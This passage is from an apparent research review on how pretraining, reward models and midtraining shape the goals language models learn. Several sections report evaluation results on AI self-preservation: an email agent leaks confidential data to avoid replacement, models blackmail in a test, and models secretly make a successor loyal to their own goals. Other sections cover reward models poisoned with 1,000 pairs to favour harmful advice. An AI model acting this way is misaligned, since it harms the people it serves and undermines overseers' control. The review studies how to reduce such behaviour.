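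Another approach looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as assertiveness. In principle, measuring how strongly a set of training texts activates that direction could predict whether training on them will strengthen the trait. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently when a prompt has it play a different character. Directions measured in the model's usual assistant role may therefore become less reliable when training moves it away from that role, which is when a forecast would matter most.

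### Forecasts for larger models

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of forecasting the side effects of training. They strengthened each of 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient, separately in three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and measured how much the other traits changed. Their methods for strengthening a trait included fine-tuning on 50 examples of it and reinforcement learning with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward.

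Some side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased their tendency towards self-preservation. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of forecast and the side effects of fine-tuning on examples.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Side effects of the same training in other models | 0.71 |
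| Average side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Side effects of asking the untrained model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Running the training on another model gave the best forecasts. Claude correctly predicted the direction of change in 64% of cases, and the models correctly predicted their own in 60%. None of the theories the researchers gave Claude, including the idea that training picks up the simplest feature that fits the data, clearly improved its predictions.

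Asking the model to show the trait is the most relevant method here because it uses the model as it was before training. The correlation of 0.58 suggests that part of the pattern of side effects is already present at that point. But the average effect of training on unrelated traits predicted the results equally well. In one model, much of this average effect was a shift back towards its base model, so some side effects may come from undoing earlier fine-tuning and have little to do with the new trait.

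For reward training, the same kind of training in other models again gave the best forecast, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for asking the untrained model to show the trait. The side effects of reward training and of training on examples correlated at only 0.42, even though both aimed at the same traits. Part of this difference may arise because another model wrote most of the examples, which could carry traces of that model's other traits. Still, a forecast based only on the pretrained model would miss effects that depend on the training method.

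Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and excluded the 24 of 240 runs in which the intended trait did not increase enough. They conclude that generalization "remains hard to predict". They also cite concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues that aims to prevent unintended generalization during training. Such interventions could help establish causation, because if removing a feature from a model changes what it learns, that is evidence beyond correlation that the feature matters.

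Other recent work forecasts different outcomes. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a description of the training data and a short trial run to predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning. In tests on more than 1,300 runs of one model, it did better than extrapolating from the early part of training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) covers a task closer to safety, in which forecasters see a set of 1,000 training examples and a model's current rate of choosing misaligned answers, then estimate how likely fine-tuning is to raise that rate.

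Of these newer studies, only Hunter and colleagues' used rewards. They rewarded one trait at a time and measured changes in the others, but did not forecast which of two equally rewarded goals a model would adopt. Cruz and colleagues came closer to that. They measured both features before reward training and then tested which one the model followed. But their model learned when to write positive or negative text, which is much simpler than a goal that an agent pursues through a long series of actions.

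## Reward models built on different language models

In the experiments by Cruz and colleagues, the reward was a separate classifier's score of the model's text. Developers of chat assistants often get the reward from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score outputs. They build the reward model from a language model, so pretraining can affect the learned goal through both the features of the model being trained and the reward.

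### From preference pairs to a score

The last layer of a language model turns its internal features into one number for each token in its vocabulary, which it uses to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a *scalar head*, which produces a single number. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the score of response y to prompt x as

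r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

where h is the list of features at the last token of the response and w is the head's list of weights.

The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label that marks one of them as better. The reward model gives the first response a probability of being the better one that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(first is better) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

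A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%, and equal scores mean 50%. Training adjusts the head, and usually the rest of the network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If the better responses in the pairs are both more accurate and longer, the reward model can fit the data by rewarding accuracy, length or a mixture of the two. The formula w·h is the linear reader from the theory section, where the more strongly represented feature got more of the credit. A policy trained on these scores learns to write high-scoring responses, which soon become unlike any in the pairs. The reward model has to generalize to score them, and how it does so may depend on the language model it started from.

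### Five pretraining runs, one set of preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Only the random seed differed between runs of the same size, and it also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then turned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, using the same preferences but different fine-tuning seeds.

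The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. At the largest size, they picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged when they were used to select the best of several new responses. When one reward model selected a response, models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower than models from the same run did. Two reward models from different runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and chat replies. Using larger models did not eliminate these differences.

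This result extends D'Amour and colleagues' finding about BERT from classifiers to reward models. Averaging the scores of several reward models is a partial remedy. With a larger reward model as judge, summaries chosen by five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

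Averaging did not remove errors that all five models shared. Training a policy to be helpful raised the share of its replies containing lists to about half, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. These errors persisted when the pretraining seed changed, so they must come from something the runs had in common, such as the preference data or the architecture. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models.

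### "Love" and "Freedom"

Language models from different companies differ in much more than their random seed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' token rankings differed.

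In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using word lists from psychology. Words of *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, and words of *communion*, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. They gave the same ten reward models 54 questions, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst.

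The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing", which would not have happened if the Llama-based models gave agency words high scores whatever the question.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a lot. If both were normally distributed, a value drawn from the higher group would exceed one drawn from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The gap was larger for Gemma-based models, which averaged five communion words and no agency words, than for Llama-based models, which averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

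A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Words about care behaved like communion words, and the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models reversed when the question asked for "the worst thing". But Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both kinds of question. This may reflect a general tendency to score those words highly, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models treat authority as good.

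The ten public models are also an uneven sample. Three of the four based on Gemma have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six based on Llama has more than 8 billion. The models' developers used different data and methods.

### The same split in the language models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves. They measured the probability that small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 gave to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama again ranked agency words higher, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed these differences.

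They also searched the shared vocabulary for the words that most distinguish the two models. By the formula for the penalized optimum in the theory section, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is, apart from scale and a constant, the reward that would turn one model into the other. This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied it by the average probability. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the score is

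½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.48. A token with probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a million scores only about 0.000005, even though its probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. This is therefore one of the largest differences between the models' answers to that question, and the researchers did not have to choose the two words in advance to find it. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

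How the difference gets into the reward model is still unclear. A language model may give "Love" a high probability as an answer when predicting text, but the scalar head that later scores the word is new. The preference pairs may train the head to reward features that different networks connect with different words. Christian and colleagues leave this question to future work on the models' internal workings.

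### Identical preferences, different starting models

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 pairs. They also drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

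In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then stabilized about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference at the end of training |
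|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Large |

Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the pairs mattered little. Larger samples also meant more training steps, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that extra steps on the same pairs would not have been enough.

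The reward model built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, seemed to widen, which an initial bias that slowly fades can't explain. The models may have learned different things from the same pairs because they represented the responses differently.

The reward models in the last row came from other developers, whose method keeps the original language-model output layer and penalizes changes that would harm the model's ability to write text. This penalty may also preserve the base model's biases, so the pair doesn't show that 630,000 examples are too few for ordinary training. Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments are needed to determine what the penalty does.

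These results resemble the threshold reading, since the amount of data needed to reduce a bias depended on the starting model. But nobody counted how many of the pairs favoured one kind of word over the other, so 100,000 pairs might contain thousands of relevant comparisons or only a few. In the studies of grammatical features, by contrast, researchers controlled exactly how many examples contradicted the proxy.

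### How much of this comes from pretraining

The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, which Google, Meta and Alibaba had already trained on their own examples and preferences. The runs therefore show that the starting model matters, but not whether its pretraining or its later training is responsible. The evidence for pretraining comes from the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions.

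Other studies suggest that this intermediate training can matter substantially. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size improved accuracy by up to 14%. Within the Llama family, starting from a version fine-tuned on example conversations instead of one that was only pretrained raised the benchmark score from 72.9 to 84.2, a gain of 15.5%. These figures measure how well a reward model judges responses, not which values it favours, but they show that the training stage developers start from can make as much difference as the company that made the model.

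Researchers could test the role of pretraining by building reward models from two instruction-tuned versions of the same pretrained model. Llama 3.1 8B would be suitable because Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have each released an instruction-tuned version. If both reward models favoured agency equally, the preference would probably come from pretraining.

Even then, it would be hard to say what in pretraining was responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, architecture, size and the way they split words into tokens. The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues avoids this problem, but knowing a model's random seed doesn't help anyone predict which responses a reward model will favour. Christian and colleagues found a gap in a consistent direction but can't isolate its cause. They also used fixed seeds, so their runs don't show how much the gap would vary by chance.

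The other main limitation is that they scored single words. People rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing in the world, and a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" may show no such preference between two long answers about a job offer. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers several tokens long, and these followed similar patterns. But this kind of search doesn't produce text like a policy's normal output.

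### A thousand pairs that address the question directly

A reward model's preferences can change much faster when the new data directly contradict them. Puri and Prakash started with two recent reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, both trained on 26 million preference pairs. Both always scored sound advice above harmful advice in the domains tested. The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 pairs about medicine or finance, labelled to favour the harmful answer.

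After the new training, the Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven domains that were not in its new training data, such as law and home safety. The Qwen-based model changed similarly. The Llama-based model lost only about 5 points on a general benchmark. In a control run, the 1,000 pairs rewarded politeness, and both answers in each pair were sound. The model trained in that run preferred harmful advice only 9.5% of the time.

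So 1,000 pairs could reverse a preference learned from millions of pairs, while a difference between Llama and Gemma remained after training on 77,000 pairs that did not specifically address it. This fits the tie-breaker reading better than the idea that the base model fixes the outcome. Existing features may still have shaped how the change spread. The head's weights hardly changed, and the network's representation of harmful answers shifted to line up with them. The effect was weaker for open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored. On these, the Llama-based model preferred harmful answers 17% of the time after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

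*Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar contrast in language models trained to answer users. The models acquired values from training on example conversations, and later training on widely used preference datasets changed those values little. Synthetic preference data built with a large gap in values could override them.

### From the reward model to the policy

Christian and colleagues expect the biases they found to appear in language models trained on these rewards, but they did not train any. None of the other studies here has traced the preference for agency or communion from a reward model's base model into a policy, though they do show that some effects of the base model reach the policy.

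Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with their T5 reward models and used the other reward models to rank the outputs. As training went on, the rankings agreed less, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs and the penalty for departing from the original policy was weak. Each policy had become tuned to how its own reward model scored outputs. That scoring depended partly on the pretraining seed, so this is direct evidence that a reward model's pretraining can influence what a policy learns. The researchers did not connect the differences to any particular value.

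*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an early 8-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. Reward models built on the Tulu 3 line raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60, even when their own accuracy varied widely. Those built on other models, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, often failed to improve the policy, although some were among the most accurate. But Tulu 3 and Meta's model share the same pretrained Llama, so this difference must have arisen after pretraining. The tasks measured skills, not values.

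The policy's own starting model also has an effect. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. From the models' choices among eight possible replies, such as "not amazing", they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two.

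Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama were each trained on two preference datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in total. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The datasets shifted them in the expected directions, but Qwen continued to give more weight to information than Llama did in every comparison. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same reward model, so its base can't explain the differences that remained between them, which came from the policies' starting points.

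One measure did converge, that of how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. With reinforcement learning, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near 0.7. With the other method, which learns directly from the pairs without a separate reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama lower. A shared reward model may therefore have overridden a difference between the policies, although Murthy and colleagues trained with each method for only one pass through the data.

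The policy and the reward model can each carry a bias, and the two biases could add up. Suppose a Gemma-based policy answers "Love" four times as often as "Freedom". With β at 10 in the formula for penalized training, a reward model that scores "Love" 0.1 higher than "Freedom" would raise these odds to about 11 to 1, while one that scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher would lower them to about 1.5 to 1. Choosing a reward model from the same family as the policy could therefore strengthen a bias that the two share, even though the results from Malik and colleagues support that choice for skills.

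An experiment could test this by training a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same pairs, then using each to train both a Llama-based and a Gemma-based policy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses part of this design to study bias that reward models learn from preference labels. It fine-tunes policies on responses selected by a reward model and examines whether the bias carries over to the policies. To study bias from the base model instead, researchers would keep the labels the same and change only the reward model's base model. They would also need to test the policies on full-length answers in which the choice between agency and communion affects the advice a user receives.

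## Changing the pretraining text while holding later training fixed

Comparing Gemma with Llama can't show which part of their pretraining matters. A more direct test is to train two copies of one network on different text and then give both the same later training. If they then pursue different goals, and the difference is too large to be chance, the text must be the cause.

Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers change the text in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a much smaller set of chosen documents. In the studies below, other language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, memos, research papers or stories. Most describe how an AI behaves, and many also explain why. These experiments vary the content of the text, whereas Warstadt and colleagues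 varied the amount of pretraining text.

### One taste in cheese, two values

Some developers publish a *model spec*, a document that sets out how their model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to supporting America. The researchers midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses the cheese preferences. These conversations are consistent with either value, or with simply liking certain cheeses.

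The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results, averaged over four training seeds, support the tie-breaker reading because the earlier text determined which value the model learned when the fine-tuning did not.

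There is another possible explanation. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American by themselves, in which case the cheese conversations would add nothing. Li and colleagues trained models on the documents without the cheese conversations and found a weaker effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated how much the two stages depend on each other. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the quantity is

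T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model trained on neither the documents nor the cheese conversations scores 0, the conversations alone raise the score to 0.05, the documents alone raise it to 0.2, and both together raise it to 0.4. Subtracting the two separate gains from the combined gain leaves 0.15, which is the part of the effect that requires both stages. If the documents only taught the value directly, this difference would be about zero.

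For Llama it was 0.16 with the America documents and −0.04 with the affordability documents. Across the six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to tell. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues ran each combination once and had to reconstruct part of the original data, so a single failure to replicate is weak evidence. But overall, the documents seem to change what a model learns from fine-tuning in some cases and simply teach it the value in others.

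### An agent that learns it will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested a behaviour that matters more for safety. In the test scenarios, a model handles a company's email, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations that followed the spec, with written reasoning before each answer. None of the conversations involved an agent using tools.

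| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining alone also did much less than the two stages together. But adding midtraining helped Qwen2.5 far more than Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the released Qwen3 models, they measured 14% for fine-tuning alone and 11% for the combination, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all the improvement.

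The advantage also depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Li and colleagues varied it from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping midtraining at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, the models needed between 10 and 60 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. With the most data, Qwen3 fine-tuned on written reasoning had a misalignment rate close to zero with or without midtraining, though the two models may still have differed in ways the test didn't measure. The scaling results come from one training seed.

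These experiments began with released models that had already been fine-tuned to act as assistants. The comparison still holds later training fixed, but the documents were added after that fine-tuning, so the result is more about earlier training in general than about pretraining.

The content of the documents also mattered. When a spec contained only rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

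### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text from the start of pretraining to test whether models learn from stories and articles about dangerous AI that an AI is expected to behave dangerously. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text.

One model was pretrained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two were pretrained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents describing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs did something harmful in one model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the other's.

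All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and the same training on 270,000 preference pairs. The researchers tested them with questions that each offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not those in another 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

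| Text about AI | Covered scenarios, before later training | Other scenarios, before | Covered scenarios, after | Other scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Most of the effect of adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text persisted through later training. On the scenarios those documents covered, the gap between the model pretrained with them and the ordinary model shrank from 36 points to 29. Removing text about AI helped less than adding the documents, and its advantage also shrank.

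The documents about harmful AIs made the model slightly worse at first, but after later training it unexpectedly made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress.

This result changed when the researchers added documents about harmful AIs only in a short stage at the end. That model made harmful choices 74% of the time before later training and 47% after it. Its gap from the ordinary model narrowed from 29 points to 6.5 but did not reverse. The direction of the documents' effect therefore depended on when the researchers added them as well as on what they said.

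The documents about well-behaved AIs initially lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but later training removed most of the differences between models on these traits.

Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so Tice and colleagues trained only one per condition. They also used no reinforcement learning. The safety examples in their later training mostly concerned users' requests for toxic or dangerous material, whereas the tests concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Later training therefore included little that was relevant to the behaviour being tested, and on the tie-breaker reading, earlier text should matter most in that situation.

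### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used some of the same documents, then added reward training. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, one on the same number about harmful AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

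On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most other chat tests, the two models trained on documents about good or harmful AIs scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on documents about harmful AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. On tasks where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

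OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment a more prominent subject in the model, whichever behaviour they described. If so, the documents strengthened a feature without teaching the model which behaviour to adopt. This experiment rewarded correct answers, so the rewards did not favour good or harmful behaviour. The results are therefore more informative about whether the effects of midtraining survive unrelated rewards than about whether midtraining determines which of two goals a model learns when both earn a reward.

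Anthropic found more lasting effects when the reward favoured the same behaviour as the documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes its intended character, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this lowered the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. They then trained four versions of a small Claude model with rewards for harmless behaviour. The three versions that had first been trained on constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth. They do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if the reward favoured cheating.

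Later training on an unrelated subject can remove the effect of a small set of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents in which organizations get better results by taking animal welfare into account. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about the same subject. The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens on the subject as the answers did. Fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions then eliminated the advantage. None of those instructions were about animals, so the loss can't be due to evidence against caring for animals.

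Other results are mixed. Baines and colleagues report that *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less so when the model had to resist pressure or conflict.

When the reward directly opposes the documents, the model tends to end up following the reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a set of rules using documents, examples and rewards. They then rewarded it for breaking one of the rules by answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through, models with this character training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same rewards. By the end the rates were about equal. A model whose character training had omitted the rule against harm was about as slow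 to start giving harmful answers, so that rule didn't cause the delay. Some other effects of the character training survived, such as less cheating on a kind of task unlike those in the reward training. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, in contrast to Li and colleagues' result.

### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues designed a test with two motives that they could separate exactly. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter. These clerks rule out unqualified crews, then choose the crew that has had the least work that year, using further rules to break ties and never considering price. The other set describes clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

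The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of the charter documents and another on 190 million tokens of the profit documents. After the same general instruction training, both copies learned from 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

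The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the motive missing from the documents. These few dozen pages of contrary examples outweighed a much larger set of documents. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The first model may have changed more because the lowest price is much easier to find than the crew that the charter favours, as the extractability account would suggest, or because the original model already leaned towards profit.

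In another experiment, midtraining did raise the amount of contrary evidence needed. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' test of the email agent with some of the good conversations replaced by bad ones. With no bad conversations, Qwen2.5 acted harmfully in 6% of cases with midtraining and 44% without. With 2% bad conversations, the rates were 31% and 65%. The midtrained model returned to the level of the original released model at 20% bad conversations, while Qwen3 did so only at 80%. This supports the threshold reading, since the same bad conversations had less effect after different earlier training. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve, but it started much higher than the rate in their main results.

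In one part of the study, the researchers trained a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, on cases where the charter and profit agreed, so a reward for correct assignments fit both goals. When the model learned from examples of these assignments, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by 34%. When it learned from rewards and answered without written reasoning, the documents raised that rate by only 8%, and models with and without them both came to prefer the cheapest crew.

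When the model reasoned in writing, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reward training, and this advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

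If Gemma already leaned towards the cheapest crew when reward training began, the ambiguous reward might have amplified that tendency, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' model of equally rewarded policies. Earlier training would still have determined the goal, but the original pretraining would have mattered more than the added documents. The experiment can't confirm this. The order of training also differed from the main experiment's, because the researchers midtrained a base model and then added the resulting weight changes to a finished chat model. Most of the study's conditions used a single seed.

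### What the documents teach

If two models differ after identical later training, the documents had an effect, but the difference doesn't show what they changed. The documents might have taught the model facts, such as that clerks follow a charter, or taught it to describe itself in a certain way. They might also have made some features easier to detect, or shown the model how to answer questions very similar to those in the test.

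The results depend partly on how closely the training documents resemble the tests. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each covered scenario. The documents about well-behaved AIs also helped on the textbook questions, but those questions had the same two-choice format and concerned the same kinds of dilemma as the covered scenarios. Fiction about kind and reliable AIs in everyday settings helped much less. The effects in OpenAI's experiment also weakened as the tests became less like the documents.

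Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the rate at which GLM followed the missing clauses from 19% to 53%, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions of equal length, so some of the apparent generalization from a principle was imitation of those examples. In a similar experiment with an invented version of Python, models followed the missing rules less often as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

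A model's statements about itself are a poor guide to its behavior. The two charter models, trained with and without the 2% of contrary examples, endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates in conversation, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link, since models with more knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had apparently learned some facts about Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

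Documents can also teach a model when a behaviour applies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They midtrained the model on documents saying that AIs may behave badly when this token is present but behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt. In some versions the advice was also in German or in verse.

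Without the token, the midtrained model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A comparison model had the same fine-tuning and prompts, with "quarantine" spelled out in ordinary tokens, but had not been trained on the documents. It gave risky advice 49% of the time. The rate of broader misbehaviour was 17% for the midtrained model and 41% for the comparison model. The midtrained model still tended to answer in German or verse, so the documents limited the spread of the harmful content without preventing the model from learning the style. O'Brien and colleagues report that the method can also work with reinforcement learning.

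The boundary was not secure, since prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back bad behaviour even without the token. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice was simpler, reduced risky advice further, and preserved the style better.

None of these experiments measured how easily the models could detect the competing features before fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could measure this in models pretrained on different texts and check whether it predicts their later choices.

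A study of much smaller networks did examine their internal workings. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with four examples showing which one to copy. Some networks got equal training on both tasks throughout. Others began with 90% copy-last examples and gradually moved to an even mix. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one task and checked whether it also began to refuse the other.

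Networks that had practised both tasks in equal amounts often refused both, while those that had begun with an uneven mix mostly refused only the intended one. To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the input. In the networks with equal practice, accuracy fell to 52% on copy-first and 43% on copy-last, so both tasks relied on this mechanism. In the networks that began with an uneven mix, accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last, which used a different part of the network. Refusal training then built on the components that already solved the tasks.

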